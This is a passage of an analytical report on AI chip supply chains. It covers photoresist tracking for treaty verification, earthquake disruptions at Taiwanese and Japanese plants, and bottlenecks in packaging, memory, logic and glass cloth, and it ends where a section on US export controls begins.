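A material that is useless for restricting AI chips can still help inspectors find an undeclared fab. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. At declared sites, they check the operator's accounts of nuclear material. To find undeclared sites, they depend on other information, including tips from national intelligence agencies. An early version of the system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Baker lists purchase monitoring among the methods that can work beyond declared sites.

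This method suits fabs in one respect, because they have to keep buying process materials. Someone could smuggle in a lithography machine and use it for years, but they would need fresh photoresist every few months.

Helium demand would be a poor signal of a secret fab. A fab with 1% of the world's chip output would use about 0.2% of the world's helium, or 0.4 million cubic metres a year. Hospitals, rocket companies and hard drive makers also buy helium, so an inspector would struggle to notice the extra demand. China can already make about 1.2 million cubic metres of ultra-pure helium a year, enough to supply three such fabs without creating import records.

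Purchases of photoresist for EUV machines would be much more revealing, since a buyer with no known fab would have few innocent explanations. A government with declared fabs could get around this by having one of them order too much and pass on the excess. Inspectors would then need a material balance for photoresist, which compares what the fab bought with the wafers it processed. Suppose a declared fab processes 100,000 wafers a month and inspectors can estimate its photoresist use to within 5%. The fab could divert enough photoresist for 5,000 wafers a month without raising suspicion. At 50 usable dies per wafer and two dies per chip, those wafers would yield 125,000 AI chips a month, if the secret fab could also get the machines, the memory and the packaging.

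So photoresist records can't show that no secret fab exists, but they can raise suspicion about a particular buyer, or about a declared fab whose orders have grown faster than its output. In the nuclear system, inspectors follow up such leads by investigating the suspect site, and an AI treaty would have to give its inspectors the right to do the same.

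## Earthquakes at Taiwanese and Japanese chip plants, 2024 to 2026

Earthquakes in Taiwan in April 2024 and January 2025 stopped the fabs that make the logic dies of AI chips, which none of the disruptions described so far had done. Both times, TSMC returned to normal production within days. In 2026, two earthquakes in Japan stopped plants that make chips, silicon wafers and photoresist. They also stopped factories of Tokyo Electron, which supplies a machine that almost every fab needs next to its lithography equipment.

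### Two earthquakes in Taiwan

On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck near Hualien on the island's east coast. More than 70% of the tools in TSMC's fabs were working again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The power stayed on, the buildings were sound and the EUV machines were undamaged.

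Even if TSMC had made nothing for those three days, its 90% share of advanced logic means supply would have fallen by only 0.90 × 3/7 = 0.4 weeks of world use. Damage to half-finished wafers was a bigger worry. A leading-edge wafer spends roughly three months in the fab, so the fab holds about 12 weeks of output at any time. Scrapping 5% of those wafers would lose 0.6 weeks of output, more than the three-day stoppage.

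TSMC did not say how many wafers it scrapped in either earthquake, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* puts the loss from the Hualien earthquake at about NT$3 billion ($93 million) after insurance. TSMC expected sales of about $20 billion that quarter and a gross margin of 52%, which implies production costs of about $740 million a week. The loss after insurance therefore equalled a little under one day's production costs, and the loss before insurance was higher.

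The earthquake near Tainan on 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but it cost TSMC more. The company lost NT$5.3 billion after insurance, or about 1.4 days of production by the same method. TSMC resumed normal production within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025), though aftershocks continued through the Lunar New Year holiday. TSMC's *January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake* (2025) warned that revenue for the quarter would be near the bottom of its forecast range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion. Revenue was $25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of the range, as TSMC (2025) reported in April. A large loss of output would probably have been visible in that figure, though it doesn't show which customers had to wait.

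TSMC has not said which process generations or packaging lines lost wafers, but the strength of the shaking at each site suggests which were most affected. Taiwan and Japan both rate shaking at a given place on a scale from 0 to 7. Chen's *Latest Update* reports that shaking from the Hualien earthquake in April 2024 reached 5 at the science parks in Hsinchu, Longtan and Zhunan, but only 4 in Taichung and Tainan. TSMC has advanced packaging plants at Longtan and Zhunan, while Fab 18, its main plant for 5 nm and 3 nm chips, is in Tainan. So the Hualien earthquake probably disturbed packaging more than leading-edge logic, while the one near Tainan probably disturbed leading-edge logic more.

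### Two earthquakes in Japan

In April 2026 an earthquake in north-eastern Japan stopped work in several parts of the chip supply chain. The memory maker Kioxia and Tokyo Electron halted work in Iwate prefecture. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, the two big Japanese wafer makers, paused plants in Miyagi and Fukushima, where early checks found no damage. The most serious stoppage was at a major photoresist plant in Fukushima, which might need weeks to return to normal output, SemiMedia reported on 21 April. The first reports gave no restart dates. South Korean chipmakers held one to three months of stock in 2019, according to press reports, which would cover a loss of a few weeks if they still hold that much.

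That earthquake barely shook the southern island of Kyushu, home to another large group of chip plants, where TrendForce reported shaking of level 1 to 2. On 28 July, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the island's Kumamoto prefecture. The government had counted 38 deaths by 25 August. The table lists the recovery dates alongside the shaking in each plant's town, taken from *令和８年熊本地震に係る被害状況等について* (2026) by Japan's Cabinet Office. Japan divides levels 5 and 6 into lower and upper halves.

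| Plant | Products | Shaking in the town | Restart | Back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas, Nishiki | Car microcontrollers | No reading of 5 or more | 29 July | 31 July |
| Ebara, Nankan | Chipmaking equipment | No reading of 5 or more | 30 July | 30 July |
| Mitsubishi Electric, Koshi and Kikuchi | Power chips | Lower 6 and upper 5 | 30 July, in part | Still expanding on 5 August |
| TSMC, Kikuyo | 28 to 12 nm chips | Upper 5 | In stages from 29 July | 3 or 4 August |
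| Tokyo Electron, Koshi and Ozu | Coating and cleaning machines | Lower 6 | 3 August | No date announced |
| Sony, Kikuyo | Image sensors | Upper 5 | 4 August | Expected by mid-August |
| Renesas, Kawashiri | Chips | Upper 6 | 4 August | 23 August |

Most of the dates come from TrendForce's *Kumamoto Fab Restart Update* (2026), Jiji Press' *Huge Kumamoto Quake Disrupts Chip Production in Kyushu* (2026) and company notices, including those from Renesas and Ebara (2026). Chiang's *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations* (2026) reported TSMC's return to normal on 4 August.

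Among the wafer fabs, stronger shaking generally meant a longer recovery. The earthquake brought down ceiling panels, cracked walls and caused leaks at Renesas's plants, according to Cleanroom Technology's *Japan earthquake disrupts semiconductor production as manufacturers suspend Kyushu operations*. Renesas's *Update 5 (FINAL)* (2026) announced that the Kawashiri plant, in the town in the table that shook hardest, could again start wafers at full capacity after 26 days. The plant still had to process those wafers before shipments could catch up.

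The loss of TSMC's Kumamoto plant hardly mattered for AI chips. The plant has less than 3% of the company's capacity, according to investors cited in TrendForce's *7.1 Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026), and its processes are several generations too old for the logic dies in current AI chips. It was also running at about 20,000 wafers a month, well below its planned 55,000, because demand for car and phone chips was weak. An analyst quoted in Chang and Lin's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* estimated that a week's halt would cost TSMC $14 million, or 0.03% of its expected revenue for the quarter.

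The stoppage could have mattered more for Sony, which buys chips from the plant. TSMC's backup plant for Sony's orders, Fab 15A, was nearly full, according to TrendForce's *Kumamoto Quake Hits JASM Fab, Impact Limited* (2026). Renesas had the same trouble finding free capacity after its 2021 fire.

### The machines that coat and develop wafers

Within the Kumamoto cluster, supply was most concentrated at Tokyo Electron's two factories. They make coater/developers, the machines that process a wafer just before and just after a lithography machine prints on it.

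An EUV lithography machine can't print a pattern on a wafer until a coater/developer has coated it with photoresist. The coater/developer drops the liquid photoresist on the wafer and spins it to spread the liquid into a thin, even film. It bakes the film to drive off the solvent, then passes the wafer to the lithography machine, which exposes the pattern. When the wafer returns, the coater/developer bakes it again and washes away part of the photoresist, leaving the pattern for the etching machines to follow. The wafer goes through this cycle for every printed layer.

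Tokyo Electron has more than 90% of the world market for coater/developers, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report*, which draws on a March 2026 interview with the company's head of investor relations. That share gives a concentration score of at least 8,100, level with TSMC's in CoWoS packaging. The subsidiary Tokyo Electron Kyushu builds the machines in two neighbouring towns, Koshi and Ozu, so production is also geographically concentrated. Tokyo Electron put its new development centre for the machines in Kumamoto too, according to SemiMedia's *TEL Unveils Advanced R&D Facility in Kumamoto to Target 1nm Tool Development* (2025).

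Both factories stopped after the earthquake and restarted six days later, on Monday 3 August. If they don't normally run at weekends, they lost only three full working days. Tokyo Electron found no major damage and expected a limited effect on its business. There are no public reports of late deliveries, but chipmakers rarely announce when a machine arrives, so a delay of a week or two could have gone unnoticed. The factories may have had little spare capacity to catch up. In April the company had told investors that its coater/developer business was growing by more than 50%, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026).

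As with ASML's scanners, a short stoppage does little harm because fabs keep the machines for years. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, slightly less than one a week. If each needs one coater/developer, six lost days held up the equipment for about one new EUV machine worldwide. In a six-month outage, about 24 EUV machines and a larger number of older lithography machines would reach fabs with no new coater/developers to serve them, and most planned expansions would stall.

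The same property makes coater/developers a possible point of leverage. A refusal to sell them would have little effect in the first month but a large one after several years. They are large machines that an inspector can count, and the number a fab buys should roughly match its number of lithography machines, so a mismatch would be worth investigating. Japan can also regulate their export. Tokyo Electron sells machines built by its subsidiaries in Japan, and 90.2% of its sales are overseas, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited*, so most of its output is subject to Japanese export law. The weakness is that the machines aren't specific to AI, since fabs also use them to make phone, car and memory chips.

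### What shortened the recoveries

Toshiba (2025) published an unusually frank account of three earthquakes at its chip plants. Peak acceleration measures how violently the ground moved at the site. It is given in gals, and gravity is about 980 gals.

| Earthquake | Plant | Peak acceleration | Days to normal output | Main delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku, March 2011 | Iwate | 827 gals | 80 | Exhaust ducts and machine repairs |
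| Hyuganada, January 2022 | Oita | 304 gals | 36 | Quartz parts |
| Noto, January 2024 | Kaga | 341 gals | 35 | Exhaust ducts and quartz parts |

After 2011, Toshiba reinforced its ceilings and ducts and put some machines on platforms that absorb shaking. It also installed a system that detects the first, weaker tremors and safely stops lithography machines before the main shaking arrives. In 2022 the building services were working again within a day and most machines within two weeks. The line still needed 36 days because replacements for broken quartz parts in the furnaces were slow to arrive. Toshiba had many of the parts at other plants, but its staff had to check the exact specification of each one.

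Toshiba responded by stocking more spares and listing them in a shared database. In 2024 that shortened the wait for parts. But the earthquake struck on New Year's Day, when few duct repairers were available, and the work took 21 days. Toshiba now assumes that ducts will break in a strong earthquake and designs them to break where workers can easily repair them.

These numbers overstate what preparation achieved between 2011 and 2022, because the ground at Oita shook much less violently than at Iwate. TSMC's newest fabs, such as Fab 18, recovered more than 80% of their tools within 10 hours of the Hualien earthquake, compared with just over 70% for the company as a whole. They may have recovered faster because TSMC builds tool anchors and seismic isolation into new fabs, but Fab 18 is also in Tainan, where the shaking was weaker.

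Comparing the same plant's recovery from two earthquakes is somewhat better. Sony's Kumamoto plant took three and a half months to recover from the 2016 earthquakes, and Sony expected it to take less than a month in 2026. Jiji Press' *Chip Plants in Quake-Hit Kumamoto Restarting Operations* (2026) attributes the faster recovery to repeated drills and fixed rules for checking the production site, but also notes that the 2026 earthquake did less damage. Renesas' Kawashiri plant improved less, from about a month in 2016 to 26 days in 2026.

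Renesas had stocks to draw on in 2026, whereas at Naka in 2021 it had almost none. Its chief executive, Hidetoshi Shibata, expected little effect on earnings because the company had "secured inventories".

Tokyo Electron's factories restarted within a week despite shaking of lower 6 on Japan's seismic intensity scale, probably in part because they assemble machines rather than make chips. A wafer fab has to recalibrate hundreds of precision tools and check thousands of half-finished wafers before it can run normally.

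### Risks that these earthquakes left untested

TSMC's large market share does not show how long an outage at its fabs would last, and no recent earthquake has caused a long one at a leading-edge fab.

Stronger shaking is the mildest of the untested risks. In April 2024 the shaking at TSMC's fabs reached intensity 5 at most, while Toshiba's Iwate plant had taken 80 days to recover from an earlier earthquake of intensity lower 6. If an earthquake stopped fabs with half of the world's advanced logic output for 80 days and nobody could replace the loss, the gap would be 0.50 × 80/7 = 5.7 weeks of world use, or 14 times the upper estimate for Hualien. An earthquake is unlikely to stop every TSMC fab for that long, because the company's Taiwanese sites are spread along most of the west coast.

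These earthquakes did not test how TSMC's plants would cope with a long power cut. TSMC kept its electricity and water in both Taiwanese earthquakes, and so did its Kumamoto plant when up to 48,530 households in the region lost power. After the 2011 earthquake, power cuts stopped even plants whose equipment was intact, such as Renesas's Takasaki factory. Toshiba's Iwate plant could not begin repairs for two and a half days because it had no power or industrial water. Each day without power delays the start of repairs by a day, even if the tools are well anchored. TSMC warns investors that it has had occasional outages and voltage dips, some of which interrupted production.

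Rehearsed inspections would help little in a blockade. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, and its fabs import wafers, gases and photoresist. TSMC's packaging plants also need HBM, most of it from South Korea, and the finished chips must leave the island. A blockade could therefore idle undamaged fabs or trap their output, and it would last until a government ended it, as with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Taiwan had about 92% of the world's leading-edge logic production, so a total stop of 26 weeks would leave a gap of about 24 weeks of world use (0.92 × 26). TSMC held 90 days of inventory in March 2024, but much of a chipmaker's inventory is unfinished wafers, which would be stuck in the same fabs.

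The destruction of a leading fab would cause the longest disruption. TSMC's second fab in Arizona suggests roughly how long a replacement would take. Workers had put the last steel beam in place by April 2024, and at the time TSMC planned to start volume production in 2028. An emergency programme could move faster, especially if other customers gave up their places in the queue for EUV machines, but it would still need the machines, trained engineers and months of test production. The three days that TSMC needed after the Hualien earthquake are almost no guide to how long replacing a fab would take, because the company still had its buildings, tools and staff.

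TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto was still under construction when the earthquake struck in July. It is due to begin mass production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2028. Kumamoto will then become a more important test, because one earthquake could stop both a leading-edge fab and the main factories for the coating machines it might need to replace.

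## The shortage of AI chips since 2023

AI chips have been scarce since 2023 because demand has grown faster than output, even though output has grown quickly. Data-centre sales at Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reached $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, 110% more than a year earlier, and buyers would have bought more. No accident or embargo caused the shortage, so it shows which links in the supply chain limit AI chip output when every plant is working.

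### The scarcest input sets the output

An AI chip needs logic dies, HBM stacks and a packaging slot, meaning the capacity to package one chip. None of the three can stand in for another, so

output = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (packaging slots) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The same kind of rule limited the Naka line after the 2021 fire and the carmakers in Elliott and Jackson's model. Suppose a chip uses two dies and eight stacks, like Nvidia's Blackwell, and suppliers can provide 2,000 good dies, 600 packaging slots and 6,400 stacks a month.

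| Situation | Chips that logic allows | Chips that packaging allows | Chips that HBM allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| Packaging doubles | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |
| HBM then rises by half | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Doubling packaging capacity raises output by only a third, because memory runs short next. Increasing memory supply by half then raises output by a quarter, at which point logic runs short.

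The rule also shows which losses reduce output. At the start, a fire that destroyed 30% of the logic supply would leave enough dies for 700 chips, so output would stay at 600, while the same percentage loss of packaging capacity would cut output to 420. The earthquake near Tainan in January 2025 probably disrupted leading-edge logic more than packaging, at a time when packaging was the limit, so it may have reduced AI chip output less than TSMC's NT$5.3 billion loss suggests.

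The amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in each chip varies by design. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB and its successor, the B300, has 288 GB, so the same supply of HBM is enough for a third fewer B300s than B200s.

### How Epoch AI estimated the use of each input

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. It compared the world's supply of each input with the amount the four companies' chips must have needed.

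Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers TSMC makes by dividing its published revenue for each process generation by an estimated price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, dividing $10.08 billion of revenue from the 5 nm generation by $17,500 a wafer gives 576,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity, the world total is 640,000. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. For HBM, it starts from Micron's estimates of the total market, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

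On the demand side, Epoch AI infers the number of chips from the designers' revenue and adjusts for changes in inventory. It also allows for production lags, so it compares the chips of 2025 with logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Three formulas from Epoch AI's methodology then turn chips into inputs:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × packaging yield)

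CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. It appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes the dies and the memory inside it.

Making a million Blackwell-type chips would take about 69,000 CoWoS wafers and 53,000 logic wafers. This estimate assumes that each interposer wafer holds 16 packages, as Nvidia's film shows, and that 90% of packages work. It also assumes that a logic wafer holds 60 dies and that 70% of those work, which is enough for 21 two-die chips. At the end of 2025, TSMC could process about 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month, while the world was making about 360,000 advanced logic wafers a month. A million chips would therefore use about a month of TSMC's CoWoS capacity but only 15% of a month's advanced logic production.

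Many of these figures are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range. It then repeats the calculation many times, each time picking a random value from every range, and reports the median result with a 90% range.

The largest uncertainty is the number of chips. Companies report revenue by division, not by chip, and each chip's share is hardest to estimate when a new model is replacing an old one. The estimates also depend on assumptions about inventory and prices. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI had to assume how much was memory, unfinished chips and finished chips. Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 are 4 to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, perhaps because Epoch AI uses a single price for the whole year.

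Outside estimates partly agree with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips in 2025, at 81,000 against 96,000. Epoch AI's later quarterly model puts the four designers' shares for 2025 slightly lower, at about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic. All these differences are far smaller than the gap between the designers' share of advanced logic and their shares of CoWoS and HBM.

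Epoch AI measures CoWoS use as a share of capacity, so a figure near 100% means that the packaging lines were full. It measures HBM use as a share of sales, so a figure near 100% means only that the four companies bought nearly all the HBM sold. Memory makers could still have had idle lines, so showing that memory was scarce requires other evidence.

### Packaging first, then memory

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
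|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (Epoch AI's range) or 120,000–140,000 (TrendForce's) |

A shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC was already limiting the supply of AI chips in 2023, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, in the last quarter of 2024, 99% in the first quarter of 2025, and 83 to 86% for the rest of 2025. Epoch AI considers its figure for the first quarter of 2025 one of its less certain estimates, but TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, also described CoWoS as sold out through 2025.

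As the packaging shortage eased, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer. The four designers bought about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. American export controls had shut Chinese buyers out of most of the market, but the share rose mainly because newer chips use more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of HBM, while its B300 has 288 GB. Nvidia alone bought 46% of the world's HBM in 2024 and 69% in 2025.

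Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. The increase in memory's share could disappear if every cost estimate were wrong in the least favourable direction, but that is unlikely. The increase is weak evidence of scarcity because designers chose to put more memory in each chip.

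Buyers' behavior is better evidence. By May 2026 all three HBM makers had sold almost everything they could make. According to Epoch AI, large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV machines for those lines.

### The limits in 2026

In 2026 advanced logic joined memory among the scarcest inputs. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 but near or above 100% from late 2025, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and Google's TPU v7 both need 3 nm wafers. AI chip designers used to get more logic capacity by outbidding phone makers, but that has become harder. TSMC reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even when others would pay more.

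On 24 March 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer said the main bottleneck was memory, while a Broadcom executive said it was TSMC's production capacity. Both could be right, because each company has its own contracts. SemiAnalysis described CoWoS as "tight but easing" in 2026, according to CNAS. But analysts cut their forecast for Google's chip production that year from four million to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough CoWoS.

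Because each company has its own contracts for packaging and memory, the shortage can be worse than it appears from world totals. Suppose one company has packaging slots for 100 chips and memory for 60, while another has slots for 60 and memory for 100. Together they have enough of both for 160 chips, but unless they trade, they can make only 120.

There is less evidence for the second half of 2026 because Epoch AI's quarterly estimates stop at the end of 2025. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that advanced logic and CoWoS were both still tight in July. The newsletter techsoda, in *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, reported that TrendForce expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end. Wei said in April that TSMC's supply would not meet demand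 until 2027, and the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Memory and 3 nm logic are therefore most likely to limit the industry as a whole at the end of 2026, with packaging almost as likely.

Chipmakers responded slowly partly because of the previous shortage. Many of the orders they received between 2020 and 2023 were duplicates, and when customers cancelled them, the chipmakers had too much capacity. TSMC and the large memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, just as demand for AI chips began to grow rapidly. A new fab takes two to four years to build, so the lower spending in those years still limits output.

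Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI chips is real. In November 2025 he estimated demand at about three times what TSMC could produce, but that may include duplicate orders, because cloud companies could be asking Nvidia, Google and Broadcom for chips to fill the same data centre. Buyers have committed far more money in advance than they did in 2020. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

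### Glass cloth and build-up film

The finished package sits on a substrate that needs glass cloth and build-up film, two materials that come almost entirely from Japanese companies. The substrate's core is a sheet of glass cloth soaked in resin. On both sides of the core, the manufacturer adds thin layers of copper wiring separated by build-up film, an insulating plastic.

Silicon hardly expands when it heats up. If the substrate expands much more, the package bends and its connections can break. The risk grows with the size of the chip. Makers of large AI chips therefore use T-glass, a cloth that expands very little. The Japanese company Nittobo makes about 90% of it, according to TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026). Nittobo melts silica-rich glass at 1,600 to 1,700 degrees Celsius, draws it into yarn and weaves the yarn into very thin cloth.

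Demand for Nittobo's cloth exceeded what the company could make. By April 2026 prices had risen by 20 to 30%, and the wait for copper-clad laminates, the sheets that other companies make from the cloth, had grown from 8–10 weeks to more than 20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. Nvidia went directly to Nittobo to secure supplies. An analyst who follows substrates had never before seen a chip designer go that far up the supply chain.

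Nittobo plans to triple its 2025 capacity by the year ending March 2029 and reach 3.6 times the 2025 level a year later, according to *What Does Nittobo Do?* (Sean, 2026). Its new Fukushima plant is not due to ship its first cloth until July 2027. Nittobo's president said of the plan to triple capacity that "even this expansion will not be enough" (TrendForce, *Nittobo Says Planned 3× T-Glass Capacity Expansion May Still Fall Short*). *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports that the company added another 20 billion yen of investment in November.

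According to Sean, the slowest part of the expansion is the furnaces that make the yarn. That limits what Nittobo can gain from its agreement with the Taiwanese company Nan Ya Plastics, which expects to weave about 20% of Nittobo's cloth by 2027. Nittobo is outsourcing only the weaving, so the yarn presumably still comes from its own furnaces. A buyer with cloth from both companies would seem to have two suppliers but would depend on one source of yarn, much as Toyota's electronics suppliers all depended on Naka.

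Independent suppliers are expanding too. Taiwan Glass is going from four high-grade production lines to twelve, according to the Taiwanese trade publisher CENS. But it was also short of capacity in June 2026, and in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, Wang (2026) expected the shortage of the best grades to continue through 2027. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) points out that new lines add usable supply only once enough of their cloth is good and customers have approved it.

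The supply of build-up film is even more concentrated. The Japanese seasoning maker Ajinomoto has more than 95% of the market, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). Yet the film is not clearly in short supply. Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, expects to meet demand until 2030 and thinks substrate factories are more likely to hold the industry back, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. Nakamura has an interest in reassuring customers, who might otherwise look for ways to avoid the film.

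The industry calls both the film and the substrates "ABF", after Ajinomoto Build-up Film, so news reports can obscure the difference between them. The clear shortage is in the substrates. In *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion The Multi Year Substrate Shortage*, Counterpoint Research estimates the gap at 20% and expects no new factories before 2027. Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have reserved substrate capacity through 2028, according to Wang's *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (2026). In November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea to expand substrate production at existing factories.

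One report does suggest a shortage of the film itself. In August 2026 Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply by 30% (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). China makes less than 5% of the film it needs. The cut followed Chinese restrictions on rare-earth exports, so it may have had more to do with politics than scarcity.

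Cheaper parts are also getting scarce. AI servers use three to ten times as many capacitors as ordinary servers. *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) reports that Murata, the largest maker of one common type of capacitor, planned to raise some prices by 10 to 40% from July.

### A comparison with the resin of 2011

T-glass is the closest present-day equivalent of the BT resin that ran short after the Tohoku earthquake. Both are little-known materials inside the substrate that come mostly from Japan. But the supply of T-glass depends on one company, while two companies shared 90% of the BT resin market.

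Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's 2011 outage left a gap equal to about 3.0 weeks of world resin use. If Nittobo had the same outage, with three weeks at zero output and four at a quarter of normal, it would lose six weeks of output, and the gap would be 0.90 × 6 = 5.4 weeks of world T-glass use. Substrate makers held two weeks to a month of resin in stock in 2011. Stocks of T-glass are probably no larger, since some suppliers have stopped quoting delivery times.

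A glass furnace may also recover more slowly than a resin plant. It has to stay hot, and during a long power cut the glass inside could harden and damage the furnace. Nittobo is expanding in Taiwan and in Fukushima, one of the prefectures worst hit by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. A severe earthquake is a real possibility in either place.

AI chips have some protection from a T-glass shortage because other products use the glass cloth too. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis cited by TrendForce, buyers of AI chips have already drawn T-glass away from BT substrates, which go into products such as phone memory. The analysis projected double-digit percentage shortages for the makers of those substrates. If supply were cut further, AI chipmakers could take more of the remaining cloth, as chipmakers did with helium in 2026. How long that would work depends on the share of T-glass that goes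 into other products, which shrinks as AI chips grow.

Build-up film is not limiting output now, but both of the Ajinomoto plants that make it are in the region around Tokyo, in Kawasaki and Gunma prefecture, and a third will not open until 2032. If one disaster stopped both plants, nearly all production of large substrates would end once stocks ran out. A company that looked for weak points by tracking prices and delivery times would notice the problem with T-glass long before the one with the film.

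### Other packagers, new memory and different chips

Packaging has the most alternative suppliers. Chen reports that shortages at TSMC have been sending work to other foundries and to assembly and testing specialists. Nvidia's film credits two of these specialists, Amkor and SPIL, a subsidiary of Taiwan's ASE.

Intel's EMIB packaging replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges, placed inside the substrate only where neighbouring dies meet. This avoids the queue for CoWoS but makes the substrate harder to produce. Counterpoint Research expects the latest version, EMIB-T, and substrates with built-in electrical components to put more strain on substrate capacity. One faulty built-in component can ruin the whole package. A chip designer that turns to EMIB because interposers are scarce may therefore face a shortage of substrates and glass cloth instead.

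New packagers can also waste scarce memory. Suppose a designer has enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 1,000 chips. A packaging line with a 95% yield would produce 950 working chips, but a new line with an 80% yield would produce only 800. The new line still adds to total output while packaging capacity is the limit, but once memory is the limit, moving work from the established line to the new one reduces output.

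Memory makers can get more HBM by building fabs, which takes years, or by converting lines that make ordinary memory. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to CNAS, so a company that converts lines gains only about 3 gigabytes of HBM for every 10 gigabytes of ordinary memory it gives up. The resulting shortages and higher prices fall mostly on phone and PC makers. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the phone market to shrink by 13% in 2026 as a result.

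Nvidia widened its choice of suppliers in June 2026 by certifying all three HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for its Rubin chips. Early estimates give SK Hynix 60 to 70% of the orders and Samsung 20 to 30%. Techsoda argues that a place on Nvidia's list now matters more than production capacity, which may be true for the competition between memory makers. For Nvidia, certification mainly shortens the time needed to replace a supplier. It doesn't increase the supply of memory from a company that has already sold all its output. If SK Hynix lost a fab, Nvidia would not have to spend months approving a new supplier, but Samsung and Micron would have few free production lines to offer, just as foundries had few for Renesas in 2021.

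Some chips use neither HBM nor CoWoS. The American company Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire wafer and puts 44 GB of memory on the wafer itself. This memory is extremely fast, but it takes 6.5 of these wafers to hold as much data as one B300. Under the earlier assumptions, one logic wafer could instead supply the dies for about 20 Blackwell chips. The Cerebras design therefore saves HBM and advanced packaging but needs many more logic wafers, which is a poor tradeoff when TSMC's fabs are full.

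Most designers are instead moving towards larger packages with more memory. The substrate for Nvidia's Rubin chip is larger and has more layers than its predecessor's. Nvidia has also introduced a separate rack, Rubin LPX, for running trained AI models. TrendForce reports that this rack has further increased demand for high-end glass cloth.

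## US export controls on China

In October 2022 the United States began to cut China off from advanced AI chips and the means of making them. Unlike an earthquake, which stops whichever plants are near it, the controls target four chosen links in the supply chain: finished AI chips, logic dies from foreign foundries, HBM and chipmaking tools. The controls also apply only to certain buyers, so chips that China can't get go to someone else. CNAS reports that when uncertainty about licences stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its capacity at TSMC to newer chips that American companies had already ordered.

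### Four years of rules

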